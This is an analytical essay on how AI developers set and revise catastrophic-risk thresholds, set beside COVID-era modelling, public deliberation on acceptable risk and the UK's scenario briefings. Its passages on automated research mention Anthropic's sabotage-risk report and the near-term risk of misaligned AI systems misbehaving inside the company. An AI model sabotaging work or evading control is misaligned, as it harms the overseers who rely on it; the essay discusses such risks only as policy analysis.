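AI thresholds are mostly defined in words, unlike the German and American rules, which used numbers. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons at systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. A model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who might number only in the hundreds.

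Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets its threshold at the point where a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind also uses lower "alert thresholds" to identify when a model may be getting close to that point.

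None of the three companies specifies how much help would cross its threshold. This matters when interpreting Active Site's trial, which comes close to ruling out a fivefold rise in novices' success for the models and tasks tested, but leaves open whether there was a 20% rise. The baseline matters too. Anthropic measures help with novel weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because that date is fixed, small increases from one model to the next add up.

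Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more exact. It is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI capabilities are improving at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

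Even an exact threshold can be hard to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 instead of 2 would mean a yearly gain of about 76 instead of 81. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

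*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed 12 companies' frameworks and found the same vagueness across the industry. None scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition outsiders could check. SaferAI argues that companies that don't state their tolerance still set one through the safeguards they choose, but nobody else can examine it or notice when it loosens.

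### Acting before the evidence is in

Despite the vague wording, both Anthropic and OpenAI have acted on their biological thresholds without establishing that a model had crossed them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger security against theft of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous answers about weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was over the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

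Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the first time it had done so for any model. It defined "High" as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it switched on the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

Neither company gave a probability, so outsiders cannot work out how much worse each thought a miss would be than a false alarm. The safeguards had small enough drawbacks that weak evidence could justify them. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a version of the filters raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. If a false alarm has those drawbacks and a miss leads to a pandemic, the decision threshold is far below 1%. Active Site later found no significant benefit from AI, but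 that doesn't show the precautions were a mistake, because even a probability of roughly 7% that AI at least doubled novices' success is enough to justify them.

A company that decides to use safeguards still has to apply them everywhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models bypassed the bioweapon filters for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded the verdict it had given in February.

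The evidence on automated research has been harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that its safety case did not depend on that determination alone.

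In November 2026, Anthropic went further and used a forecast to declare the current threshold met. According to Zinner, it told US securities regulators on 10 November that it had based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". Zinner defends the use of expectations on the grounds that a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is done.

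A forecast gives earlier warning but leaves outsiders less evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, but readers who want to know whether Anthropic set the threshold in the right place have to trust the two organisations that saw the data.

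### Yellow lines, red lines and missing scores

A developer with a single threshold has to choose between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on strong evidence. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two lines instead. The red line marks an outcome the lab considers intolerable, and the yellow line gives early warning that a model could contribute to one. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and suitable for routine use with monitoring. Models between the lines need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should suspend development or deployment of models beyond the red line.

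The lab tested 18 models released by July 2025 and found that none crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said that any stronger claim would need a more detailed study of the threats. Anthropic had likewise reported two months earlier that it could not rule out danger, without claiming to have found it.

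The zones are easy to understand, but the action a colour calls for may no longer be possible. Thirteen of the 18 models had openly released weights. If one of them belongs in the yellow zone, nobody can put it under controlled deployment, because other people already have copies. A developer would have to check such a model against the yellow line before releasing it.

Frameworks can also include a test or its results without specifying what score would cause concern. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) discusses a test in the August 2026 report of how far models could substitute for the company's researchers. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use scored 62.8%. The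 policy's threshold is full replacement, but the policy doesn't specify how close a score of 62.8% is to that.

Anthropic avoids fixed scores on the grounds that tests go out of date, and that a test chosen in advance may miss a new risk or be stricter than the danger warrants. This is a fair objection to binding scores but less persuasive against provisional ones, because a developer could state before testing what result would worry it, and explain why if it later disregarded that result.

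### What false alarms cost

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing is risky too. Withholding an AI model may delay a medical treatment or deprive programmers of a tool for finding security flaws. The error-cost rule has the same problem if evaluators treat the harm from a miss as unlimited. The decision threshold then falls to zero, and they would have to flag every model that could conceivably be dangerous.

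Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He cites its benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he expects AI to be among the best defences against careless or malicious uses of AI. But he wants developers to slow down, and proposes laws that would require risk assessments and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can catch up. Giving up sales makes this precaution more credible than a warning alone. However, a pause in releases does less to address misuse or sabotage inside the company, where Anthropic, in its policy, expects the near-term risk from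 misaligned AI systems to be most relevant.

Supporters of caution can answer Sunstein by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Suppose missing a danger causes a loss of 1,000 units. A safeguard that causes a loss of 1 unit is worth adding when the probability of danger exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A long pause that causes a loss of 100 units is worth it only above 100/1,100, or about 9%. So "cannot rule it out" may be enough to justify a safeguard such as a filter, but far too little to justify a long pause. Shanghai AI Lab's two lines follow the same logic, although the lab does not assign losses to them.

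False alarms may also make people stop listening. For *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 modellers, advisers and policymakers from 13 countries and jurisdictions about their use of epidemic models during the pandemic. The interviewers asked many of them to name their biggest mistake. One cited using worst-case scenarios to justify actions, especially in public, and another cited being too pessimistic. A third saw a risk in making models the main reason for a lockdown.

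The same list also includes the opposite mistakes, such as underestimating deaths and playing down the models' predictions. Hadley and colleagues paraphrased the answers and did not measure whether pessimistic modelling had reduced public trust. Their list supports the narrower conclusion that people who had used worst cases to win an argument sometimes regretted it. An official can prepare for a bad outcome without presenting it as the reason for a policy.

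Developers' precautions depend less on public attention than lockdowns did, because a filter works whether or not users take the threat seriously. But the "High" label can still lose its meaning for regulators and journalists. OpenAI also treated later models as "High" in biology, including the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August 2025. When every new flagship gets the same label, readers can't use it to tell which is more dangerous.

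### Thresholds that move

Developers may also change a threshold just as their models reach it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

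Anthropic has revised its thresholds for autonomy and research several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Turned the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint for further tests, and added a threshold for AI research |
| March 2025 | Split the research threshold into automating entry-level work and dramatically accelerating progress |
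| April 2026 | Clarified that "doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

The last revision took effect on 8 July 2026, and the August risk report assessed Anthropic's models as of a week later. The company said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, but that this had proved hard to put into words. That is plausible, since a steady trend is weaker evidence of runaway progress than a rising one. But the change also narrowed the threshold when the company's models were very close to it. Developers can narrow safeguards in the same way. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It said a biological attack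 was more likely to involve bypassing the filters than stealing a model.

Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that they should sometimes relax their rules, but wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because companies in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons to discount one. Established practice in other industries supports his view. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk.

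A fixed threshold can also stop being useful, as Germany's case-based limit did once vaccines had spread. When a company changes a threshold, outsiders struggle to tell whether it has learned something or is backsliding. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and it recommends change logs that give reasons. Anthropic publishes such a log, which is the source of most of what outsiders know about how its thresholds have moved. Because these changes are public, Anthropic would look less consistent than a company that changed its rules quietly.

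### Capability and risk

A model can have a dangerous ability and still pose little risk, if safeguards block it or nobody with bad intentions can use it. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and capability is only one contributor to either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that the same models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

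This is a strong objection to treating every crossing as an emergency, but not to having capability thresholds, which are meant to give warning before harm occurs. The CDC's two maps illustrate the trade-off between early warning and accuracy. Case counts rose earlier than hospital admissions but became a worse guide to severe illness as immunity spread. Admissions were closer to the harm officials cared about, but they rose a week or more after the infections that caused them. Capability tests resemble the case counts. A developer who waited for evidence of actual attacks would have a better measure of risk but much less time to respond.

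*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes basing capability thresholds on expected harm. A developer would first decide how much harm is acceptable, then work out what level of capability would exceed it with given safeguards. The weakest step is linking capability to harm, because there is far less evidence for that link in AI than there was for the link between cases and hospital admissions.

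### Which threshold lessons carry over

German officials gave a reason for setting the threshold at 50, so people could argue about it. The threshold could rise if districts hired more contact tracers, and should fall if tracing failed at 30. A developer could likewise base a biological threshold on what its defences can handle, such as the number of determined attempts to bypass its filters that staff can detect and stop in a month. Once the reason for a threshold is stated, it is harder to move the threshold for a different reason without anybody noticing.

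The CDC's switch suggests how to revise a threshold openly, because anyone could apply the old and new rules to the same counties and see how much of the change on the map came from the rule. In its log for July 2026, Anthropic explains the new wording of the research threshold but does not say whether any model would have crossed the old one. Anthropic could add that in a sentence without revealing any secret about how the models work.

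Feedback is much weaker in AI. German and American officials received new figures every day and could see within weeks if a threshold was too high. A developer that sets a biological threshold too high may find out only after an attack. That favours a lower threshold with a safety margin, as SaferAI recommends. Anthropic once required a buffer between its models and the next threshold, equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power, but dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science could not support a precise figure. The more cautious choice would have been to keep a rough buffer until a better one was available.

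Developers also aren't accountable to the public in the way the German leaders were when they raised their threshold from 35 to 100 in three weeks. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

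## The case for stating values openly and settling them with the public

Someone who favours caution still has to decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and AI developers have mostly decided this themselves. Their definitions of severe harm differ widely. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI called harm severe if it killed or gravely injured people in the thousands, or if the damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept. Almost all of the 12 companies assessed scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input when setting their risk tolerance.

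Advocates of public involvement argue that evaluators cannot avoid some value judgments, because they have to choose a question, a method and a standard of evidence. The experts who make these judgments may have different values from the people who will live with the results, and knowing virology or machine learning does not give them a better claim to decide how to trade lives against money or freedom. The advocates conclude that experts should state their value judgments openly and that the people affected should help to make them.

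Betz also appeals to democracy, but wants experts to keep their values out of their advice rather than state them openly. This disagreement matters most when the value judgments that remain in the advice could change a decision.

### Disclosure and participation

In 2014, during a dispute over European rules on hormone-disrupting chemicals, Kevin Elliott and David Resnik argued that nobody can realistically keep values out of science that informs major regulatory decisions when the evidence is inconclusive. Hiding those values may damage public trust, so they wanted scientists to state them openly. Disclosure leaves the choice of values with the scientist, but a reader who disagrees can discount the result.

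Public participation gives people other than the modellers a say while the choice is still open. In *Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model*, Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues (2021) call for modellers to explain their value judgments in terms that non-experts can follow, and to invite the public to help make them. They build on Douglas's argument that public values belong in the technical work as well as in the decision that follows it.

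If modellers disclose that they ignored a vaccine's milder side effects, a reader learns about the gap but still has no estimate of those side effects. Somebody has to ask for that estimate before the modellers finish their work.

### A vaccine model from British Columbia

In April 2021, a team of modellers compared giving front-line workers in British Columbia the AstraZeneca vaccine immediately with delaying their vaccination. The vaccine could cause VITT, a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder. The team estimated total deaths in the province from COVID-19 and VITT under each option, and compared an individual's risk of dying after immediate vaccination with the risk of dying while waiting. It concluded that the benefits "far outweigh" the risks, both for society and for individuals over 40, or over 30 in high-risk areas.

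One of the modellers, Amin Adibi, then worked with Harvard, Winsberg and the philosopher John Symons to examine the value judgments in the model. The main choices were these:

| Choice | What the modellers included | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Infections, hospital stays, deaths, Long Covid and VITT | Costs and non-fatal side effects, such as heavy periods |
| Differences between people | Age, sex and front-line work | Race, income, postal code, household size and other details of occupation |
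| VITT risk | 1 in 153,000 with 21% dying, and 1 in 100,000 with 40% dying | Higher estimates, such as 1 in 50,000 |
| People infected by each case | 1.15, 1.35 and 1.5 | Values below 1.15 |

A lack of good data may explain some of the omissions, but modellers without good local figures on infections by race can use poorer figures, borrow some from elsewhere, or decide that the model would be too misleading to build. Harvard and colleagues argue that this choice is partly ethical. They also find value judgments in the conclusion, because somebody decided that the evidence was strong enough to publish it and that "benefits" meant deaths avoided instead of, say, better quality of life.

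The choice between the two VITT estimates could change the advice. The European Medicines Agency's estimate implies about 1.4 deaths per million people vaccinated, and the one from Canada's immunisation advisers implies 4. Suppose that a woman who works from home would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying if she caught COVID-19, and that the vaccine would protect her fully from the first day. Taking it at once lowers her risk of death if her chance of infection while waiting is above 0.14% on the European figures, or above 0.4% on the Canadian ones. If that chance is 0.3%, she should take the vaccine at once according to the European estimate, but wait according to the Canadian one.

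The modellers ran both estimates but did not publish break-even points like these. Harvard and colleagues suggest publishing them so that people who fear VITT more than COVID-19 can find their own answer. They think some people over 40 had good reason to wait, such as those who worked from home in northern British Columbia, where each case was infecting only about one other person.

Harvard and colleagues do not show that different choices would have reversed the advice for the province, and they accept that more people would probably survive if fewer refused the vaccine. Their argument is therefore stronger against the advice to individuals than against the policy. They also suggest that modellers' values may affect what a model includes, since those who care most about the total number of lives saved may be less likely to include details that would give some people a reason to refuse. They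 offer this only as a hypothesis, but health economists in an earlier study reported leaving age and sex out of their models to prevent discrimination.

It is hard to say who "the public" would have been in this case. Front-line workers bore the risk of VITT, while their customers and patients shared the benefit of fewer infections. Harvard and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest starting with people whose values and knowledge have been persistently excluded from modelling because of racism, sexism or colonialism. Someone who thinks every citizen should have an equal chance of being heard might prefer a random sample. Choosing between these approaches is also a value judgment, so participation cannot remove such judgments.

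### Models that treat everyone alike

*Why gender and sex matter in infectious disease modelling* points out that many epidemic models assume a uniform population. Suppose that 80% of a city's residents can work from home and 2% of them catch a virus, while 12% of the others catch it. The citywide infection rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. A model that reports only this average gives the right total but hides that one group faces six times the risk of the other. *Health inequalities in infectious disease modelling* argues that models that include social and ethnic differences can be used to answer different questions, including who will suffer most in an epidemic and which measures will reach the people most at risk.

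School closures are an example. Silva, Del Valle and Plank (2025), in *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy*, note that almost every country closed its schools during the pandemic, and that the models behind these decisions often left out marginalised groups. Closures particularly harmed children who relied on school meals, had disabilities or lacked internet access at home. Silva and colleagues want models to report gaps in educational attainment, lost income and effects on mental health alongside cases and deaths. They also want parents to help design the models, partly because parents may think of alternatives that modellers miss.

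Minimising total illness can itself favour people who are already better off, since protecting them often costs less. Zachreson, Savulescu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions*, raise this problem and propose that modellers build competing values into their models. In their example, a model compares four ways of tracing contacts:

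- no tracing
- voluntary phone interviews
- a voluntary app that shares data only after a positive test
- compulsory tracking devices that send everyone's location to the authorities

If illness falls with each step down the list, the model should also report how much personal information people give up, so that officials can see what they would be trading for better health. Zachreson and colleagues want modellers to work within priorities agreed through consultation rather than set the priorities themselves.

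Including more groups has drawbacks too. Detailed models need a lot of data, and collecting it may intrude on people's privacy. Figures on race can stigmatise a group, or carry past discrimination into the model if some people had less access to testing. A modeller may therefore have good ethical reasons to leave out a difference between groups, but should give those reasons instead of presenting the omission as purely technical.

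Lack of time is a more serious obstacle. Zachreson and colleagues concede that a crisis may leave no time to examine a model's ethical assumptions, in which case those assumptions pass unnoticed into policy. That is a reason to discuss them before a crisis. Officials could have convened a citizens' jury on contact tracing in 2019, but not in mid-March 2020.

### Intelligence tests and AI benchmarks

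AI researchers also have to decide what to count. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare AI benchmarks with IQ tests and argue that both measure a "thick" concept, one that describes and evaluates at the same time, like "healthy" or "open-minded". Calling a person or a program intelligent describes what they can do and praises it, so whoever chooses the tasks helps decide which abilities deserve praise.

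Some psychologists try to avoid this by defining intelligence statistically, as the factor that scores on many mental tasks have in common. But researchers still have to choose the tasks, and a different set may give a somewhat different factor. They also have to decide what a good test should predict, such as school results, job performance or health, and which of these matters most depends on what people value.

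A benchmark can also influence what developers build. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, a test of language understanding, involved matching sequences of text. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask how much this focus helped the transformer, the design behind today's language models, displace alternatives that might have captured other aspects of language. They cannot tell, because nobody gave the alternatives the same money and attention.

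Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li praise HELM, a language-model benchmark from Stanford, for openly treating its choice of tasks as a value judgment. Its designers chose tasks for their social importance, including detecting toxic language, and listed what they had left out. HELM is a good example of disclosure, but its designers still made the choices themselves. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li recommend that conferences review the ethical risks of benchmarks, but admit that researchers do not yet know how to make such reviews legitimate, for instance through public deliberation.

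The public can help settle value judgments without voting on facts. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li limit values to background decisions, such as which tasks to include. Once those are settled, only evidence and truth should determine how well a model did. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, the public could have helped decide whether a 20% rise in novices' success was worth detecting, but not how many novices succeeded.

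"Dangerous" is a thick concept too, and companies' safety frameworks involve similar choices about what to include. SaferAI found that nine of the 12 companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks or weapons. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on explaining why they had excluded other risks. A company that tests for help with bioweapons but not for manipulation of users has judged which harms matter, or at least which to study first.

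### Surveys on acceptable AI risk

The most direct recent evidence on how much AI risk people would accept comes from Australia. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should AI be at least as safe as commercial aviation? | 94% expected this |
| Would you support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |
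| Would you accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer? | Half would not |

Even a 50-year delay had majority support. These results suggest that many Australians would accept much slower progress to lower the risk. But the near-unanimous answer was about a standard with no stated downside, and opinion was much more divided when people were asked to weigh a small risk against very large benefits. The aviation standard is also hard to turn into a threshold. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, but he compares it with expert forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. An evaluator would have to decide how to compare the two before using the 94% figure.

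Americans' answers to broader moral questions were more mixed. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. Neither question was about a level of risk, so the results do not contradict the Australian ones.

Pollsters can make the trade-offs clearer. The advocacy group AIPI (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each. This should discourage people from agreeing with a policy just because it sounds safe, although AIPI still had to decide which objection was strongest.

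The results of a public consultation depend as much on who is recruited as on how the questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, along with differences in wording and two years of progress in AI. A consultation of volunteers like these could reach very different conclusions from one that recruited a cross-section of the country.

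### What a citizens' assembly could settle

Assemblies and juries give people more time than surveys do to hear evidence and argue. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The organisers compared the results with control groups. A month later, an assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers also surveyed 734 residents. Neither exercise was meant to decide how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

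The subject may seem too technical for such a group. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked how far thresholds based on computing power are appropriate, and how to measure real systems against a threshold. Few members of the public could answer either question, but organisations with policy staff could. One that replied was ACT | The App Association, a trade association for small technology companies, whose *Comments of ACT* (2024) supported "responsible and pro-innovation governance". It was entitled to give its view, but an open call for technical comments tends to attract groups with money at stake.

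More people can take part when the question is easier. For *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026), researchers asked a jury of Brussels residents about an AI system that would ration electricity during brownouts. Residents can judge whether a hospital, a factory or a block of flats should lose power first without knowing how the software works. It is also harder for a lobby to pack the jury when the organisers select its members, although the organisers can still influence the result through their choice of expert witnesses.

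*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour. Assemblies should decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, and later review whether institutions acted accordingly. Specialists should diagnose technical incidents, because the work is urgent and some of the information may be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly helped set beforehand.

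The error-cost rule could turn an assembly's answer into a risk threshold for evaluators. Organisers could ask how many false alarms people would accept to avoid one missed danger, given that each false alarm might delay a useful product by some months. But people will disagree. If half the assembly says 9 and the other half says 49, their thresholds are 10% and 2%, so the first half would accept an estimated risk of 7% and the second would not. Evaluators could report both verdicts, or the assembly could agree on a voting rule before it hears the estimate.

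Ziosi and colleagues say affected members of the public should help work out how to define acceptable risk from frontier AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds, but were divided on exactly how to set them.

Even a well-run assembly may only legitimise what its sponsor already wanted to do. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which Xiyue cites as a model, also illustrates this risk. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its 150 members' proposals "without filter". In June 2020 he immediately rejected three of the 149 proposals, and his government later weakened others. When the members met again in early 2021, they rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

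An AI company would face a similar temptation if it consulted the public after building a model it was eager to sell. It could reduce the suspicion by asking the public for a threshold before it had any test results, saying in advance which decisions that threshold could change, and explaining any departure from it. If the company would release the model whatever the assembly said, it should publish a threshold under its own name.

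## How the choice of scenario shapes the result

After an assembly or a company decides how much risk to accept, it still needs an estimate of the risk, which depends on the scenario. Someone who runs a scenario works out what would follow from its assumptions, without claiming to expect that outcome as a forecaster would. The choice of assumptions can change the estimate more than anything in the calculation.

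### The scenarios in Report 9

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, the paper known as Report 9, compared doing nothing with two kinds of policy. Mitigation slows an epidemic but lets it grow, while suppression pushes the number of people each case infects below 1, so that cases fall. With R0 at 2.4, the results for Great Britain included these:

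| Scenario | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s, mostly for three months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everybody and school closures, over two years | 13,000 | About a third of capacity |

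In the suppression scenario, the government starts distancing and closes schools when intensive care units diagnose 100 COVID-19 cases in a week, and relaxes both when the number falls to 25. Distancing is in force 77% of the time.

Much of the gap between mitigation and suppression comes from how long the team assumed each policy would last. The team tested the same package of case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone as both mitigation and suppression. Over three months, it cut deaths by only 13–19%, because the virus spread again once the restrictions ended. Over two years, with distancing in force 68–87% of the time, it cut deaths by 81–83%.

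The top row, with 510,000 deaths, is the baseline for the others. Ferguson and colleagues called that scenario unlikely, since people would take precautions without being told to. Comparing a policy with this baseline therefore credits it with some lives that people's own precautions would have saved. The number still became the best-known result, and Nguyen criticized the report for presenting it as a fact about the country.

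The team counted deaths, intensive care beds and time spent under distancing. It set aside the ethical and economic implications, though it warned that suppression would have enormous social and economic costs. Yet it concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". That follows if "viable" means keeping hospitals within capacity. A reader who accepted every figure could still have asked whether the benefit justified perhaps 18 months of distancing, and the report did not estimate the harm that distancing would cause.

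### The briefing of 31 October 2020

Seven months later, Boris Johnson announced England's second lockdown at a televised briefing. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart of possible daily deaths over the winter if neither policy nor behaviour changed. The chart had four curves from different modelling groups, and the highest, from Public Health England and Cambridge, passed 4,000 deaths a day. The slides, published by the UK government (2020), dated the curves to the week of 9 October and labelled them "scenarios - not predictions or forecasts".

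The curves were about three weeks old, so anyone could compare their first part with actual deaths. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, used software to read the values for 1 November off the chart. The Public Health England and Cambridge curve stood at about 1,000 deaths a day, Imperial College's at 486, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's at 266 and Warwick's at 234. The actual average was just over 200, about a fifth of the value on the Public Health England and Cambridge curve, which attracted the most attention. New restrictions can't explain much of that gap, because the regional tiers had begun only in mid-October and deaths lag infections by several weeks.

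Vallance explained the curves to MPs three days after the briefing. According to the transcript in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020), the groups had worked from an R between 1.3 and 1.5, with a possible 10% rise during the winter. Small differences within that range compound quickly. Eight weeks contain about 8.6 rounds of infection if each round takes 6.5 days, as Report 9 assumed. Ignoring immunity, infections would grow roughly 10-fold (1.3^8.6) at the bottom of the range and roughly 33-fold (1.5^8.6) at the top.

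The groups had drawn the curves to help the government prepare a new reasonable worst case, which in UK emergency planning is a bad but plausible scenario used for preparation, not prediction. A hospital manager deciding how many spare beds to arrange has good reason to look at the highest curve. But television viewers who had just heard that the country needed a lockdown would naturally assume that the chart showed what would happen without one. The label was correct, but in that setting it could do little to prevent this misunderstanding.

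In *Improving Covid-19 Data and Evidence Communication*, Dent, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, describes an earlier case. On 21 September, Vallance showed a single scenario in which cases doubled every week. He stressed that it was not a prediction, but politicians and journalists widely treated it as one. Dent recommends showing an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario together, and avoiding an odd number of scenarios because audiences settle on the middle one. The October chart had an even number of curves, but people picked out the highest.

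Cambridge itself had already produced a lower estimate. On 12 October, the university's biostatistics unit projected 588 deaths for 30 October. On 21 October it projected 324 for 31 October, and on 28 October it projected 241 for 5 November. The BBC's report *Covid* adds that officials already knew at the time of the briefing that the older curve was far above the real figure. None of this proves that anyone chose the chart to frighten people. Vallance apologised to MPs for any confusion.

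The government did correct two other slides, which showed projected hospital admissions and deaths over the next six weeks. City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reports that the top of the range for deaths in early December fell from about 1,500 a day to 1,010. A note on the new slides attributed the change to an error in the interquartile ranges and said the insights were unaffected. Dent found that hard to accept because the original range already spanned a factor of two on the day after the data ended, which made no sense.

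These six-week projections also show how hard it can be to tell a scenario from a forecast. SPI-M-O (2020), SAGE's modelling group, marked them "not forecasts" because the projections left out future changes in policy and behaviour. But it also called them its best assessment of the epidemic's potential course, and Vallance told MPs that earlier ones had closely matched the real numbers. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said ministers would find it hard to reject advice that hospitals were about to run out of room, whatever the projection was called.

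The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* criticised the briefing on 5 November. Johnson had referred to the reasonable worst case, but the government had not shared the data and assumptions behind it, and the sources for the slides appeared three days late. The regulator wanted governments to publish a model's outputs, methods and main assumptions whenever they cite it in public. Vallance (2020), in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, agreed that prompt publication was important and pointed out that SAGE had already released over 400 items.

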